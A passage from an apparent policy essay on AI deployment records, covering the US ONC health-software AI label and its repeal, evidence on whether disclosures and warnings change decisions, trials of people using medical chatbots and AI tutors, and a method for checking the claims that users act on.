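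The template has good questions about the human side of a decision, which most model cards omit, but it doesn't require each claim to have its own evidence. Departments were also slow to fill it in. The government made the standard mandatory for central departments in February 2024, but the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported that only 33 records had appeared by January 2025. With so few entries, a department's absence from the register doesn't show that it has no such tools.

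### The label on American health software

The United States went beyond guidance for one kind of product. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies patient-record software, and hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. In 2021, 96% of hospitals had it. Under the HTI-1 rule of January 2024 (ONC, 2024), the certification covered predictive tools supplied with the software, such as one that warns that a patient may be developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.

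From January 2025, developers had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users for each tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what they covered: who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks, its training data, how the developer validated it, how well it performed, and the plan for maintaining and monitoring it. People soon called the attributes a model card or a nutrition label. Developers also had to manage the tools' risks.

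In December 2025 ONC proposed to remove these duties in a further rule, HTI-5. Besides citing a presidential order on removing barriers to AI, ONC (2025) gave four reasons:

- Developers had reported that most clinicians lack the time or the technical background to use the information during care. ONC had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or modified one attribute.
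- The expected benefits had not appeared.
- The duties applied to developers of certified record software and not to many other companies selling similar AI.
- Developers said that the duties were burdensome and held back innovation.

ONC's second reason was that it had found no research showing that the label had improved how hospitals evaluate or use AI. In HTI-1, it had estimated that better-informed hospitals would choose more sensitive software for detecting sepsis, and that this alone could save up to $3 billion over ten years. It now concluded that it had been wrong to assume that hospitals and clinicians would find the information valuable.

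Ben-Shahar and Schneider, two law professors, make a more general version of this argument in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014). They argue that lawmakers choose mandatory disclosure because it looks helpful, costs the government little and offends few people. Each new document leaves less attention for the others, and the people who do read it often can't use what they learn to make a better choice. If they are right, a legal duty to keep deployment records would mostly produce files that nobody opens until something has gone wrong.

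Such a file could even do harm. A hospital committee that has received 31 answers from a developer may feel it has checked the tool, when it has only collected the developer's account of it. The label also takes up time that the developer's engineers could have spent on the software. A large company can spare that time more easily than a new competitor whose product might be better.

The size of the cost remains unclear. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports a saving of $1.55 billion, but that figure covers the whole rule, which removes 14 certification criteria and revises seven. The AI label is only part of one revision. In the proposal, ONC bases its estimates on developers' hours. For example, it estimates that dropping 32 other criteria would save developers between 272,344 and 456,052 hours a year, or $38 million to $63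 million at $139 an hour.

The only cost ONC counted was the time people would need to read the rule. It assumed 644 readers would spend four hours each, at a total cost of $284,132. It did not count what hospitals would spend to get the missing information some other way. It also assumed that developers would mainly invest their savings in new technology rather than directly reduce what hospitals pay.

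ONC's rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), is final but not yet in force. It appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October, and its AI changes take effect on 28 December. ONC had proposed to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria, and *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) describes the final version as significantly scaled back. The final rule still removes the AI label. The developers' trade body, the EHR Association (2026), said it was still studying the rule but was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations.

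### What the critics replied

A large majority of the public comments on the label opposed removing it, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some commenters said that ONC had the wrong reader in mind, since a clinician on a night shift has no time to study training data. They argued that the label is needed by those who decide whether to buy the tool and later compare its performance with the developer's promises. AMIA (2026), the medical informatics association, supported HTI-5's general aims but warned that removing the AI transparency criteria could create unintended risks.

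This is a good reply, though ONC's remark about missing evidence did include administrators. But that evidence would probably be missing whether or not people used the label. Hospitals don't normally publish which screens their purchasing staff have opened. Developers could presumably count the visits, but ONC's proposal cites no counts. For the claim that clinicians don't engage with the label, it cites a letter from the EHR Association, which represents the companies that had to write the labels. The label had also existed for less than a year when ONC made its proposal, which is very little time for a hospital to buy a tool and for researchers to study the purchase and publish the results.

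In 2022 the California Department of Justice began asking hospitals how they dealt with racial and ethnic bias in commercial decision tools (California Department of Justice, 2026). Many said that they relied on the vendor's own assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and that they generally had little insight into how it worked because the vendor treated important details as proprietary. The inquiry began before HTI-1 existed, so it is evidence that hospitals needed information, but not that the label supplied it. It also gives some support to the fear of false comfort, since a hospital that already takes the vendor's word might also trust a longer document from the same vendor.

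California also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies. About 90% of more than 150 respondents rated AI transparency as important. People who join such a coalition are likely to say so, and their answers don't show that they read the documents. The coalition's voluntary model cards are better evidence of demand, since California says that 36 health systems have used them. But those systems got their cards without this federal rule, which supports ONC's case. Smaller hospitals may not have the bargaining power to do the same.

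Hospitals also have a legal duty under federal anti-discrimination rules to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision tools use race, sex, age or disability as inputs. HTI-5 leaves that duty in place but removes the label, which was one of the easiest ways to find out. ONC's point about uneven treatment is fair, since a hospital can't easily compare a tool that has 31 answers with one that has none. California responded that certified software is so widespread that standards for it influence the whole industry, and that ONC should improve the label if clinicians find it hard to use.

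A written claim can be useful even if no clinician reads it, because an investigator can hold the company to it. In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software for summarising patients' records. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which the attorney general alleged was probably inaccurate. The company denied wrongdoing. The case began with an advertisement, which suggests that the EU was sensible to define a system's intended purpose partly by its sales material.

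Nonalgorithmic compares the label with another federal programme, a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatment in advance. In Texas the software approved 62% of requests, and approvals rose to 84% after clinicians' review, so the clinicians approved about 58% of the requests that the software had not. The software wasn't necessarily wrong each time, since it may be designed to pass doubtful cases to a person. But no developer's label could have contained these figures, because they come from records of the software in use. A regulator that can require only so much paperwork might learn more by asking deployers for numbers like these than by asking developers for a 32nd attribute.

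### Whether anyone reads the document

Research on other documents supports ONC's suspicion about ordinary users. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 people shopping for software opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it.

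In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2020) asked 543 students to join an invented social network whose terms required users to give up their first-born child as payment. About 74% skipped the privacy policy. Students spent an average of 51 seconds on the terms of service, which would have taken at least 15 minutes to read at a normal pace. About 98% did not notice the clause about the child.

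These studies are good evidence that patients wouldn't read a deployment record, but weaker evidence about a hospital's purchasing committee, whose members are paid to read documents and can refuse to buy. The only comparable result for AI documentation is that downloads rose moderately after researchers added cards to models on Hugging Face, and a download doesn't show that anyone used the card to judge the model.

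Food labels suggest that having to publish information may also lead companies to change their products. *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects* (Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues, 2019) combined 60 studies and found that labelling reduced people's energy intake by 6.6%. Labelling was also associated with a 64% reduction in the artificial trans fat that manufacturers put in their products, although only a few studies measured this. If that figure is roughly right, labelling had its largest effect on the companies that had to print the labels. A developer that must publish how its sepsis tool performs in older patients might likewise improve the tool, or at least test it on them. ONC's proposal discusses whether clinicians and hospitals used the AI label, but not how the label affected developers.

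HTI-1 may have been too lenient to give developers much reason to improve their products. If a developer had no results from outside its own test data, the software could simply indicate that the information wasn't available.

### Whether a warning changes the decision

A documented limit is useful only if the people who read it also act on it. Hospitals have long used software that warns doctors about drug allergies and dangerous drug combinations. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2006 review by van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of such alerts. Many of the overrides were probably reasonable, since a patient may have taken both drugs safely for years. But doctors who keep dismissing irrelevant warnings are likely to dismiss relevant ones too.

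Some web browser warnings have worked better. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. These warnings block the page until the user decides whether to continue. Firefox users continued past about a tenth of the warnings about malicious software and fake websites, and Chrome users up to a quarter. They continued past a more technical warning about insecure connections 33% of the time in Firefox and 70% in Chrome. Design may explain part of the gap between the browsers, although their users and the sites they visit also differ.

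A warning can also deter people too much. In 2003 and 2004 the FDA warned that antidepressants might increase suicidal thinking in young people, and the press covered the warnings heavily. *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior after FDA warnings and media coverage* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) examines patients of 11 US health plans. By the second year after the warnings, antidepressant use among adolescents was 31% below its earlier trend, while poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which the study used as a sign of suicide attempts, were 22% above theirs. Other researchers have disputed whether poisonings are a good measure of attempts. Even so, the fall in use shows that a stated risk can change what doctors and patients do, and the warnings may have put off patients whom the drugs would have helped.

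### The cautions in *State v. Loomis*

An American court has already ordered something like the limits section of a deployment record. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge had a report containing scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. Loomis received six years in prison and appealed, partly because the tool's method was secret and he couldn't examine how it had produced his scores.

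In *State v. Loomis* (2016) the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider the scores but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required any report containing the scores to give the judge five written cautions:

- The company treats its method as a trade secret, so nobody can see how it weighs the factors.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.
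- Some studies have asked whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin.
- Its makers designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

This describes limits better than most model cards do. It identifies an untested population, an unintended use and a claim about individuals that data about groups can't support. But it gives no error rate and doesn't tell the judge what to do differently. A judge who reads that the tool was never validated in Wisconsin might ignore the score, give it slightly less weight, or rely on it as before.

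Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the cautions in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*. They asked 878 Americans who had served on juries to review 50 real past cases, estimate each defendant's chance of reoffending, and decide whether to grant bail. The cautions changed people's estimates and confidence but not their bail decisions, and people became no better at identifying the defendants who went on to reoffend. Rewriting the cautions in plainer language made essentially no difference, and neither did telling people how inaccurate the predictions were.

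The participants were not judges, and bail decisions differ from sentencing decisions. Judges might take an order from their own supreme court more seriously, or they might be more set in their habits. Still, the study directly tested court-ordered wording on a large sample, and its results suggest that a written limit does not prevent overreach by itself. Evaluations also need to measure decisions, because a survey that asked only about confidence would have made the cautions appear to work.

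### Disclaimers on chatbots

Chatbot makers have meanwhile been dropping one of the simplest written limits, the statement that the system is not a doctor or cannot replace one. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou found such disclaimers in 26.3% of language models' answers to medical questions in 2022 and in just under 1% in 2025. The study didn't measure whether patients were worse off without them.

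*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) tested disclaimers and other aids on 400 people, who were given difficult reasoning and estimation tasks with advice from a language model. Some saw a disclaimer telling them to check the advice, and others saw different aids, such as highlighting on the uncertain parts. The aids generally made people less likely to follow bad advice, but mostly failed to make them better at telling good advice from bad. A disclaimer that makes a user equally suspicious of every answer prevents some errors but also leads the user to reject some correct answers.

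More specific wording seems to work better. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people to answer medical questions with help from an AI search tool. When the tool expressed doubt about its answer in the first person, people agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects. Unlike a notice at the bottom of every page, doubt attached to a particular answer can show readers where to check, but it helps only if the system expresses doubt about the answers that are likely to be wrong.

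These studies suggest that a general caution in a separate file is one of the weakest ways to limit what people do. Warnings work better when they are specific, appear at the moment of decision and interrupt the action. A clinic that wants to stop staff using an untested camera would do better to have the software reject that camera's photographs than to mention the camera in a record. It would still need the record to decide which cameras the software should accept.

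### Results that could settle the dispute

ONC and its critics disagree mainly about facts that somebody could have measured. The easiest step would have been to require developers to count how often people in each hospital opened the label and record whether they were clinicians or administrators. ONC's first reason would have been much weaker if purchasing teams at most hospitals had opened the label before buying a tool. If almost nobody had opened it, the critics would have had to explain how it was useful.

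Opening a label isn't enough, however, so a proper test would look at what hospitals did next. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) provides a useful baseline from a 2023 survey, conducted before the label existed. Of the hospitals that used predictive models, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on local data and 44% had checked them for bias. ONC could fund a trial in which developers give the full label to a random half of the hospitals considering a tool. The trial would need about 170 hospitals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in local accuracy checks from 61% to 75%, at the usual 5% significance level.

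The end of the requirement also creates a rougher natural experiment. From 28 December, some developers will probably keep publishing the attributes and others will stop. Researchers could compare how the two groups' customers change their checks over time, though developers that keep publishing may have more careful customers to begin with.

A second trial would have to test the limits themselves. Some clinics would get a tool with no stated limits, some the same tool with a written record of them, and some a version that enforces them in software. Researchers would count how often staff used the tool on patients or for purposes outside those limits, and how often a limit kept a patient from getting useful help.

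If the written record sharply reduced misuse, that would justify extending something like Article 27 to private employers and clinics. If only the enforced limits worked, lawmakers should require those limits and only the documentation needed to set them. If neither the label nor the record changed anything, ONC would be right about the readers. The remaining arguments for a legal duty would be that developers test their products more carefully when they have to publish the results, and that investigators can hold them to what they wrote.

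## Whether test results hold once people use the system

Trials with real users suggest that a developer's test results carry over to ordinary use in some settings. In others, people got far less out of a system than expected from its scores, and sometimes they did worse than people who didn't have it. If results always carried over, a law could simply require the developer to publish them, and most deployers could copy the developer's card into their own records.

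This problem existed before chatbots. In the Thai eye clinics described earlier, nurses had trouble taking photographs that the software would accept. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a different difficulty, found in a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. An AI model beat 78% of them on one measure of accuracy and 90% on another, but showing them its output did not improve their performance on average. Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team at Harvard ran the study, blames "automation neglect", meaning that the radiologists gave the output too little weight.

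### A chatbot that could name the disease

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial, run from August to October 2024, that gave 1,298 adults in Britain one or two written medical scenarios each, such as a student who develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. The trial randomly assigned participants to use one of three chatbots or to join a control group, which used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches and their own knowledge. Participants imagined that they were the patient and chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. They also listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right action for each, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

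The models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the whole scenario at once. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, so if a third of the chatbot users succeeded, about 47% of the control group did. Chatbot users were right about what to do less than 44.2% of the time, which was not significantly different from the control group. The models alone were right on that question only 56.3% of the time, so users account for less of the shortfall there.

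Bean and colleagues searched the conversations to find out where the correct answers had gone.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Relevant conditions in the average participant's answer (95% interval) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 |

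Part of the loss happened because people left out information. In a close reading of 30 conversations, 16 began with only some of the necessary information, and in seven of those the user mentioned more symptoms later. Participants also ignored a relevant condition in nearly half of the conversations that mentioned one, even if every correct final answer came from a chatbot. The chatbots typically suggested about two conditions. About a third of the suggestions were relevant, compared with 39% of the conditions in participants' final answers, so participants did only slightly better than they would have by choosing among the suggestions at random.

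The models also made mistakes. Two people described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and GPT-4o told one to rest in a dark room and the other, correctly, to go to hospital. The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) prints the second person's message, in which they wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever".

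A deployer choosing among these models could easily have picked the wrong one. Command R+ mentioned relevant conditions most often in conversation, yet its users listed the fewest, though chance could explain some of the differences between models. Exam scores were also a poor guide to how well users would do. Models sometimes scored above 80% on medical licensing questions matched to the scenarios, while their users scored below 20% on the scenarios themselves.

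Developers often replace human testers with a second language model that plays the patient, which is much cheaper. When Bean and colleagues tried this, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and the scenarios they did badly on were not the ones real people did badly on. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) nevertheless recommends simulated conversations as a cheap layer of testing before studies with people. On 60 difficult cases with the same simulated patient, trainee doctors reached the right diagnosis 48% of the time and language models 27%. Using simulation for early testing seems sensible, since a model that can't get the facts out of a simulated patient is unlikely to get them out of a real one, but a deployer couldn't conclude from a pass how real patients will fare.

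Most medical benchmarks skip the stage of talking to the patient because they give the model a finished case. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this missing work the "preformulation gap" and cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the one they finally accepted. If talking to the patient contributes that much to diagnosis, a high score on finished cases shows only that a model can handle the steps that follow.

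Bean's participants were not ill, and they earned £2.25 each. A frightened patient might try harder, or might describe the symptoms even less clearly. The study also used chatbots from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score better on benchmarks but are unsure whether people using those models would do better too.

### Better homework and worse exams

A school that buys an AI tutor wants its pupils to do better when they no longer have it. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested whether pupils did, using nearly a thousand pupils in Turkey. The pupils were in grades 9 to 11 during the 2023–24 school year, according to Tech & Learning. Some practised mathematics with GPT-4 in an ordinary chat window, some used a version that gave hints instead of answers, and the rest had no AI.

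The chat window raised practice grades by 48% and the hinting version raised them by 127%. Compared with pupils who had never had AI, those who had used the chat window scored 17% lower on a later exam without help, and those who had used the hinting version scored about the same. The higher practice grades therefore did not show that pupils had learned more with either tool.

Both tools also ran on the same model, GPT-4. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that they differed only in prompts and guardrails, which any deployer can change. The school therefore could not have learned from any card for GPT-4 which result to expect.

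Later experiments don't all favour guardrails. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports one in which unrestricted AI tutoring raised scores on an unassisted exam by 0.34 standard deviations, enough to lift an average student to about the 63rd percentile. The gain with restricted access was 0.13, which could easily be chance.

AI has also compared well with human tutors. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned people to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor for the GRE, an exam for applicants to graduate school, and found that AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial by Google and the tutoring company Eedi, covered 165 pupils in five British schools. Pupils who had help from Google's LearnLM model solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for those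 with human tutors alone.

The largest of these trials also had the most encouraging result. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, worked with 55 classes and 7,200 students between spring 2025 and spring 2026. Two of the researchers had also worked on the Turkish study. Instructors designed AI tools for their own students, and classes were randomly assigned to use them immediately or wait a term. In a comparison of classes, the tools raised exam scores, mostly from supervised exams on paper, by 0.26 standard deviations. The 95% interval runs from 0.02 to 0.51, so the true effect could be tiny or very large. One study of trials in schools found a median gain of 0.10.

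The instructors built 33 types of tool, from role-playing exercises to coaches that answered a question with another question, and the trial was too small to show which of them worked. A university that buys one of these tools therefore can't cite the 0.26 as evidence for it. The trial supports a policy of giving instructors technical help and the freedom to build something for their own class, at least in applied science and mathematics.

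A better model may not help users much by itself. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in learning between versions of ChatGPT, although GPT-4 scores higher than GPT-3.5 on reasoning benchmarks. The analysis could have missed a modest difference.

### Doctors who got a different workflow

Early trials with doctors had results much like those of the radiology study. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own. In a 2025 trial, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patients' care but took longer.

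In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested 70 American doctors using the written cases and scoring from the 2024 trial. They gave GPT-4 detailed instructions to analyse each case independently of the doctor, compare its diagnoses with the doctor's, and criticise both. Doctors using ordinary resources scored 75%. Those who saw the AI's analysis before giving their own scored 85%, and those who answered first and revised after seeing it scored 82%. The AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from either group that used it.

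Everett and colleagues credit the workflow, because GPT-4 alone and doctors with ordinary resources both scored about the same as in the earlier trial. This is reasonable, though the two trials used different doctors. The 75% is the score of doctors who answered before they saw the AI's analysis, so some of their improvement to 82% may have come from looking at the case again.

The doctors' scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. It also mattered whether the doctor or the AI answered first. In a sample of cases where the doctor had answered first, the AI's supposedly independent analysis contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% where the AI had gone first. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion may have to hide the doctor's answer from the model.

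Less experienced people can gain more. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 students. Those with a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. On one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85% of students with the model were correct and none of the others were. These students presumably knew better than Bean's participants which findings mattered and what the suggested diseases were.

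A hospital can't yet assume that the average result from trials of clinicians using AI will apply to it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched for studies up to June 2025 and found ten. In the two that scored diagnosis and management together, AI help raised clinicians' scores by an average of 4.9 percentage points. But the prediction interval, the range in which a new trial's result would probably fall, ran from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. With only two trials the range was bound to be wide, but it is the relevant range for a hospital, because using AI there would be like running a new trial.

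### Patients with real appointments

The best evidence that simulated results can hold with real patients comes from AMIE, Google's system for medical interviews, which had already matched or beaten primary care doctors in tests with actors. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients of a Boston clinic talked to a version built on Gemini 2.5 Pro before an urgent care visit. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases. Reviewers who didn't know which diagnoses and treatment plans were AMIE's rated its diagnoses about as highly as the doctors', and judged its treatment plans similarly safe but less practical.

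Unlike the chatbots in Bean's trial, AMIE leads the interview. It asks about symptoms, looks for gaps in the information it has, and summarises the patient's account so that the patient can correct it. This addresses the missing information that hindered Bean's participants.

The patients also had an easier task. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and everyone had an appointment, so nobody had to decide from the chat whether to seek care. The study excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints, and participants couldn't use a phone. A doctor watched every conversation and corrected errors afterwards. None of the 100 conversations needed stopping, but the true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be as high as 3% at 95% confidence. The patients' doctors had read AMIE's list before the visit, so the list may have influenced some of the diagnoses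 that the researchers later used to mark it.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial of ordinary users without a doctor watching. Between November 2025 and May 2026, 802 American adults used the Google Health app to prepare for a medical visit. They all talked to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had minimal instructions for some users and for the others followed a set workflow that gathered background, explained what to expect and suggested questions for the doctor. Among those who answered a survey, 73.8% felt prepared with the workflow, compared with 57.0% without it. Clinicians rated 67.2% of the completed workflow conversations as comprehensive throughout, compared with 50.6% of the others.

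Patients' ratings and clinicians' ratings were not significantly correlated, so a deployer with only the clinicians' scores couldn't have worked out which patients felt ready. The trial also had no group without AI, so it shows that the workflow did better than a plain chatbot but not that either did better than using no AI.

### What a trial lets a deployer claim

Mukundan and colleagues explain that a randomised trial is useful because it can show that using a system improves an outcome compared with an alternative, even if nobody understands how the model works. But the result applies to the system, people and workflow together. Doctors may have asked for missing facts or rejected bad suggestions, so a better average outcome doesn't show that the system's outputs were true, or that patients could safely use it without the doctors.

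Evidence about the outputs has to come from other sources. Mukundan and colleagues cite a test in which physicians examined 888 chatbot answers to patients' questions and judged between 5% and 13% unsafe, depending on the chatbot. The testers chose the questions, so these percentages aren't the rates in everyday use. Still, given these results, a hospital couldn't infer from a successful supervised trial that each answer is fit to act on.

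The outcome also has to match the benefit that the deployer claims. A trial showing that AI summaries save doctors an hour a day would support a claim about time, but the summaries might still omit a pending test. Two 2025 studies by Williams and colleagues, which Mukundan and colleagues discuss, examined the summaries themselves. In the test of emergency summaries mentioned earlier, GPT-4 often invented or omitted content. In the other study, GPT-4 Turbo's summaries of hospital stays were more concise and coherent than physicians' summaries, but they were less complete and contained more errors. Neither result shows what a doctor would do after reading the summary. A hospital needs both the error counts and the trial, and the trial should measure missed tests as well as time saved.

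Applying a trial somewhere else takes further assumptions. In the simplest case, the deployer knows which characteristic *z* of its users changes the effect, and the effect on each kind of user is the same in both places. Then

effect in the new setting = Σ<sub>z</sub> effect(*z*) × P<sub>new</sub>(*z*).

Suppose a tutor raises marks by 6 points for pupils who usually attempt a problem before asking for help, and lowers them by 4 for everyone else. In a trial where 80% of pupils usually attempt the problem first, the average gain is 4 points. In a school where 30% do, the same tutor lowers marks by 1 point on average. The school can survey its pupils to find this percentage, but it can't calculate the average effect unless the trial reported the effect for each group separately.

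### When to borrow a result and when to test

Developers' test results carry over best when people have little influence over the system's inputs or the interpretation of its outputs. A company that uses the tested model and instructions to sort invoices overnight might need to check only that its invoices are similar to those in the test. Bad results may also carry over more reliably than good ones. If a chatbot gives poor advice when it has all the facts, a clinic has good reason to reject it for patients who will supply only some of them.

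A deployer needs a local test, or a trial of the same product with similar users, in four common situations: users decide what to tell the system, users choose among its suggestions, the deployer writes its own prompt, or the claim is about what people can do later without help. The requirement for similar users can be hard to meet. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* cites August 2026 research in which explanations from a skin-diagnosis system affected clinicians and lay people differently, so a clinic shouldn't assume that a feature helpful to its doctors will also help its patients.

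The most useful study would repeat Bean's trial with several current models and new scenarios, since the old ones may be in the training data. Some participants would use an ordinary chat window, and others a version that interviews them as AMIE does. The control group would still use its normal resources, which now include chatbots for many people. Tan and colleagues cite a poll in which one in four American adults use AI for health advice. With 600 answers in each group, as before, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 44% to 52% in the share of answers that give the correct course of action. Testing several models would also show whether the models that score best on their developers' cards also help users most.

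Researchers would then have to find out whether patients are better off. A health service could offer the assistant to a random half of its patients and count unnecessary emergency visits and serious illnesses that people waited too long to get treated. Serious delays are rare, so the trial would need many thousands of patients.

A clinic can check for a large drop in performance with far fewer people. Suppose a developer reports that its chatbot names a relevant condition in 95% of cases, and the clinic asks 20 volunteers to use the chatbot on one written case each. If the 95% carried over, the chance that 15 or fewer volunteers would name a relevant condition is about 0.3%. If only seven did, as Bean's results would suggest, the clinic would know within an afternoon that it couldn't copy the developer's figure into its record.

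## How to compare the stated claims with the claims users act on

A chatbot could pass the clinic's afternoon test and still mislead patients who take "this condition is possible" to mean "this is what I have". The developer's figure would still hold at the clinic, but the patients would be acting on a claim that nobody had tested. To find out whether this is happening, a deployer has to compare what people do with the outputs against what the deployment record supports.

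### When a lead becomes an identification

Police use face recognition software to compare a photograph of an unknown suspect with a database of known faces. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells such software, summarises the guidance that officers should treat a match only as a lead and find other evidence before making an arrest, for instance by checking the suspect's alibi or talking to a witness.

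A hypothetical example shows why this limit is sensible. Suppose the software searches a million faces, and each innocent person has a one-in-a-million chance of matching. The offender is in the database half the time and always matches when present. On average, two searches then produce two false matches and one correct one, so about a third of matches are correct. The software is very useful for narrowing down a million people, but if officers arrested everyone who matched, about two in three arrests would be wrong.

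ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes how police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year after Osorio showed he had not been at the bank when someone presented the cheque. He is suing a detective in Florence, Kentucky, for false arrest and malicious prosecution. According to his complaint, the department's policy treats face recognition only as a source of leads and doesn't let it establish identity by itself. He accuses the detective of relying on the match alone.

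On 6 November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the suit, holding that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also held that, at this stage, the detective doesn't have qualified immunity, which shields officials from some lawsuits. The court has not yet decided whether the detective did what Osorio alleges.

If the complaint is right, the department's stated claim was "this man is worth investigating", but the arrest depended on the claim "this man committed the fraud". The department had the software to investigate crimes like this one, so a reviewer who checked only the subject of each search would have found nothing wrong.

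There are other cases like Osorio's. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that US marshals arrested a 50-year-old woman at gunpoint in Tennessee in July 2025. She is suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million, and CaraComp reports that the Fargo police deny wrongdoing. ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026) covers a similar suit by a Florida man against several agencies. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years.

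That count doesn't measure how often police treat a lead as an identification, because it includes only arrests of innocent people that came to light. An officer who skips the alibi check and arrests the right person by luck has relied on the same unsupported claim, but the arrest probably won't lead to a lawsuit. A department could learn more by taking a random sample of arrests that followed a match and checking what other evidence officers had at the time. It should be wary of counting a witness's choice from a photo line-up as other evidence, since the software chose the suspect for looking like the offender.

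### Six steps for comparing the claims

The same check can work for any system that informs decisions. A deployer would:

1. Draw a random sample of decisions that people made with the system's help.
2. Reconstruct the claim each decision needed, from the file, any reason codes and a short interview.
3. Have two coders independently match that claim to the deployment record.
4. Label each decision as within the validated claim, resting on a stronger claim, or out of scope.
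5. Give more weight to the decisions that could do more harm.
6. Retrain people, change the interface, narrow the permitted use or gather new evidence, and then draw a fresh sample.

The deployer samples decisions rather than prompts because a log of prompts over-represents the users who send the most. A lawyer might send 20 prompts about one letter and one prompt about a settlement worth far more. Some decisions, such as advising a client not to sue, also leave little record, so the deployer has to search its files for them.

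In the second step, the coders look for the weakest claim that would make sense of what the person did. This claim depends on what else the person knew and checked, so one memo can support several acted-on claims. The table applies this step to the law firm's research assistant. The firm's record supports the claim that fewer than 3% of reviewed memos about termination clauses in Ontario have a substantive defect.

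| What the lawyer did with the memo | Weakest claim that makes sense of it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Took search terms from it, then did her own research | It may suggest useful cases | Within the claim |
| Reviewed it line by line and based her advice on the cases it cited | It probably cites the controlling cases | Within the claim |
| Sent it to the client without reviewing it | The draft is reliable without review | Stronger |
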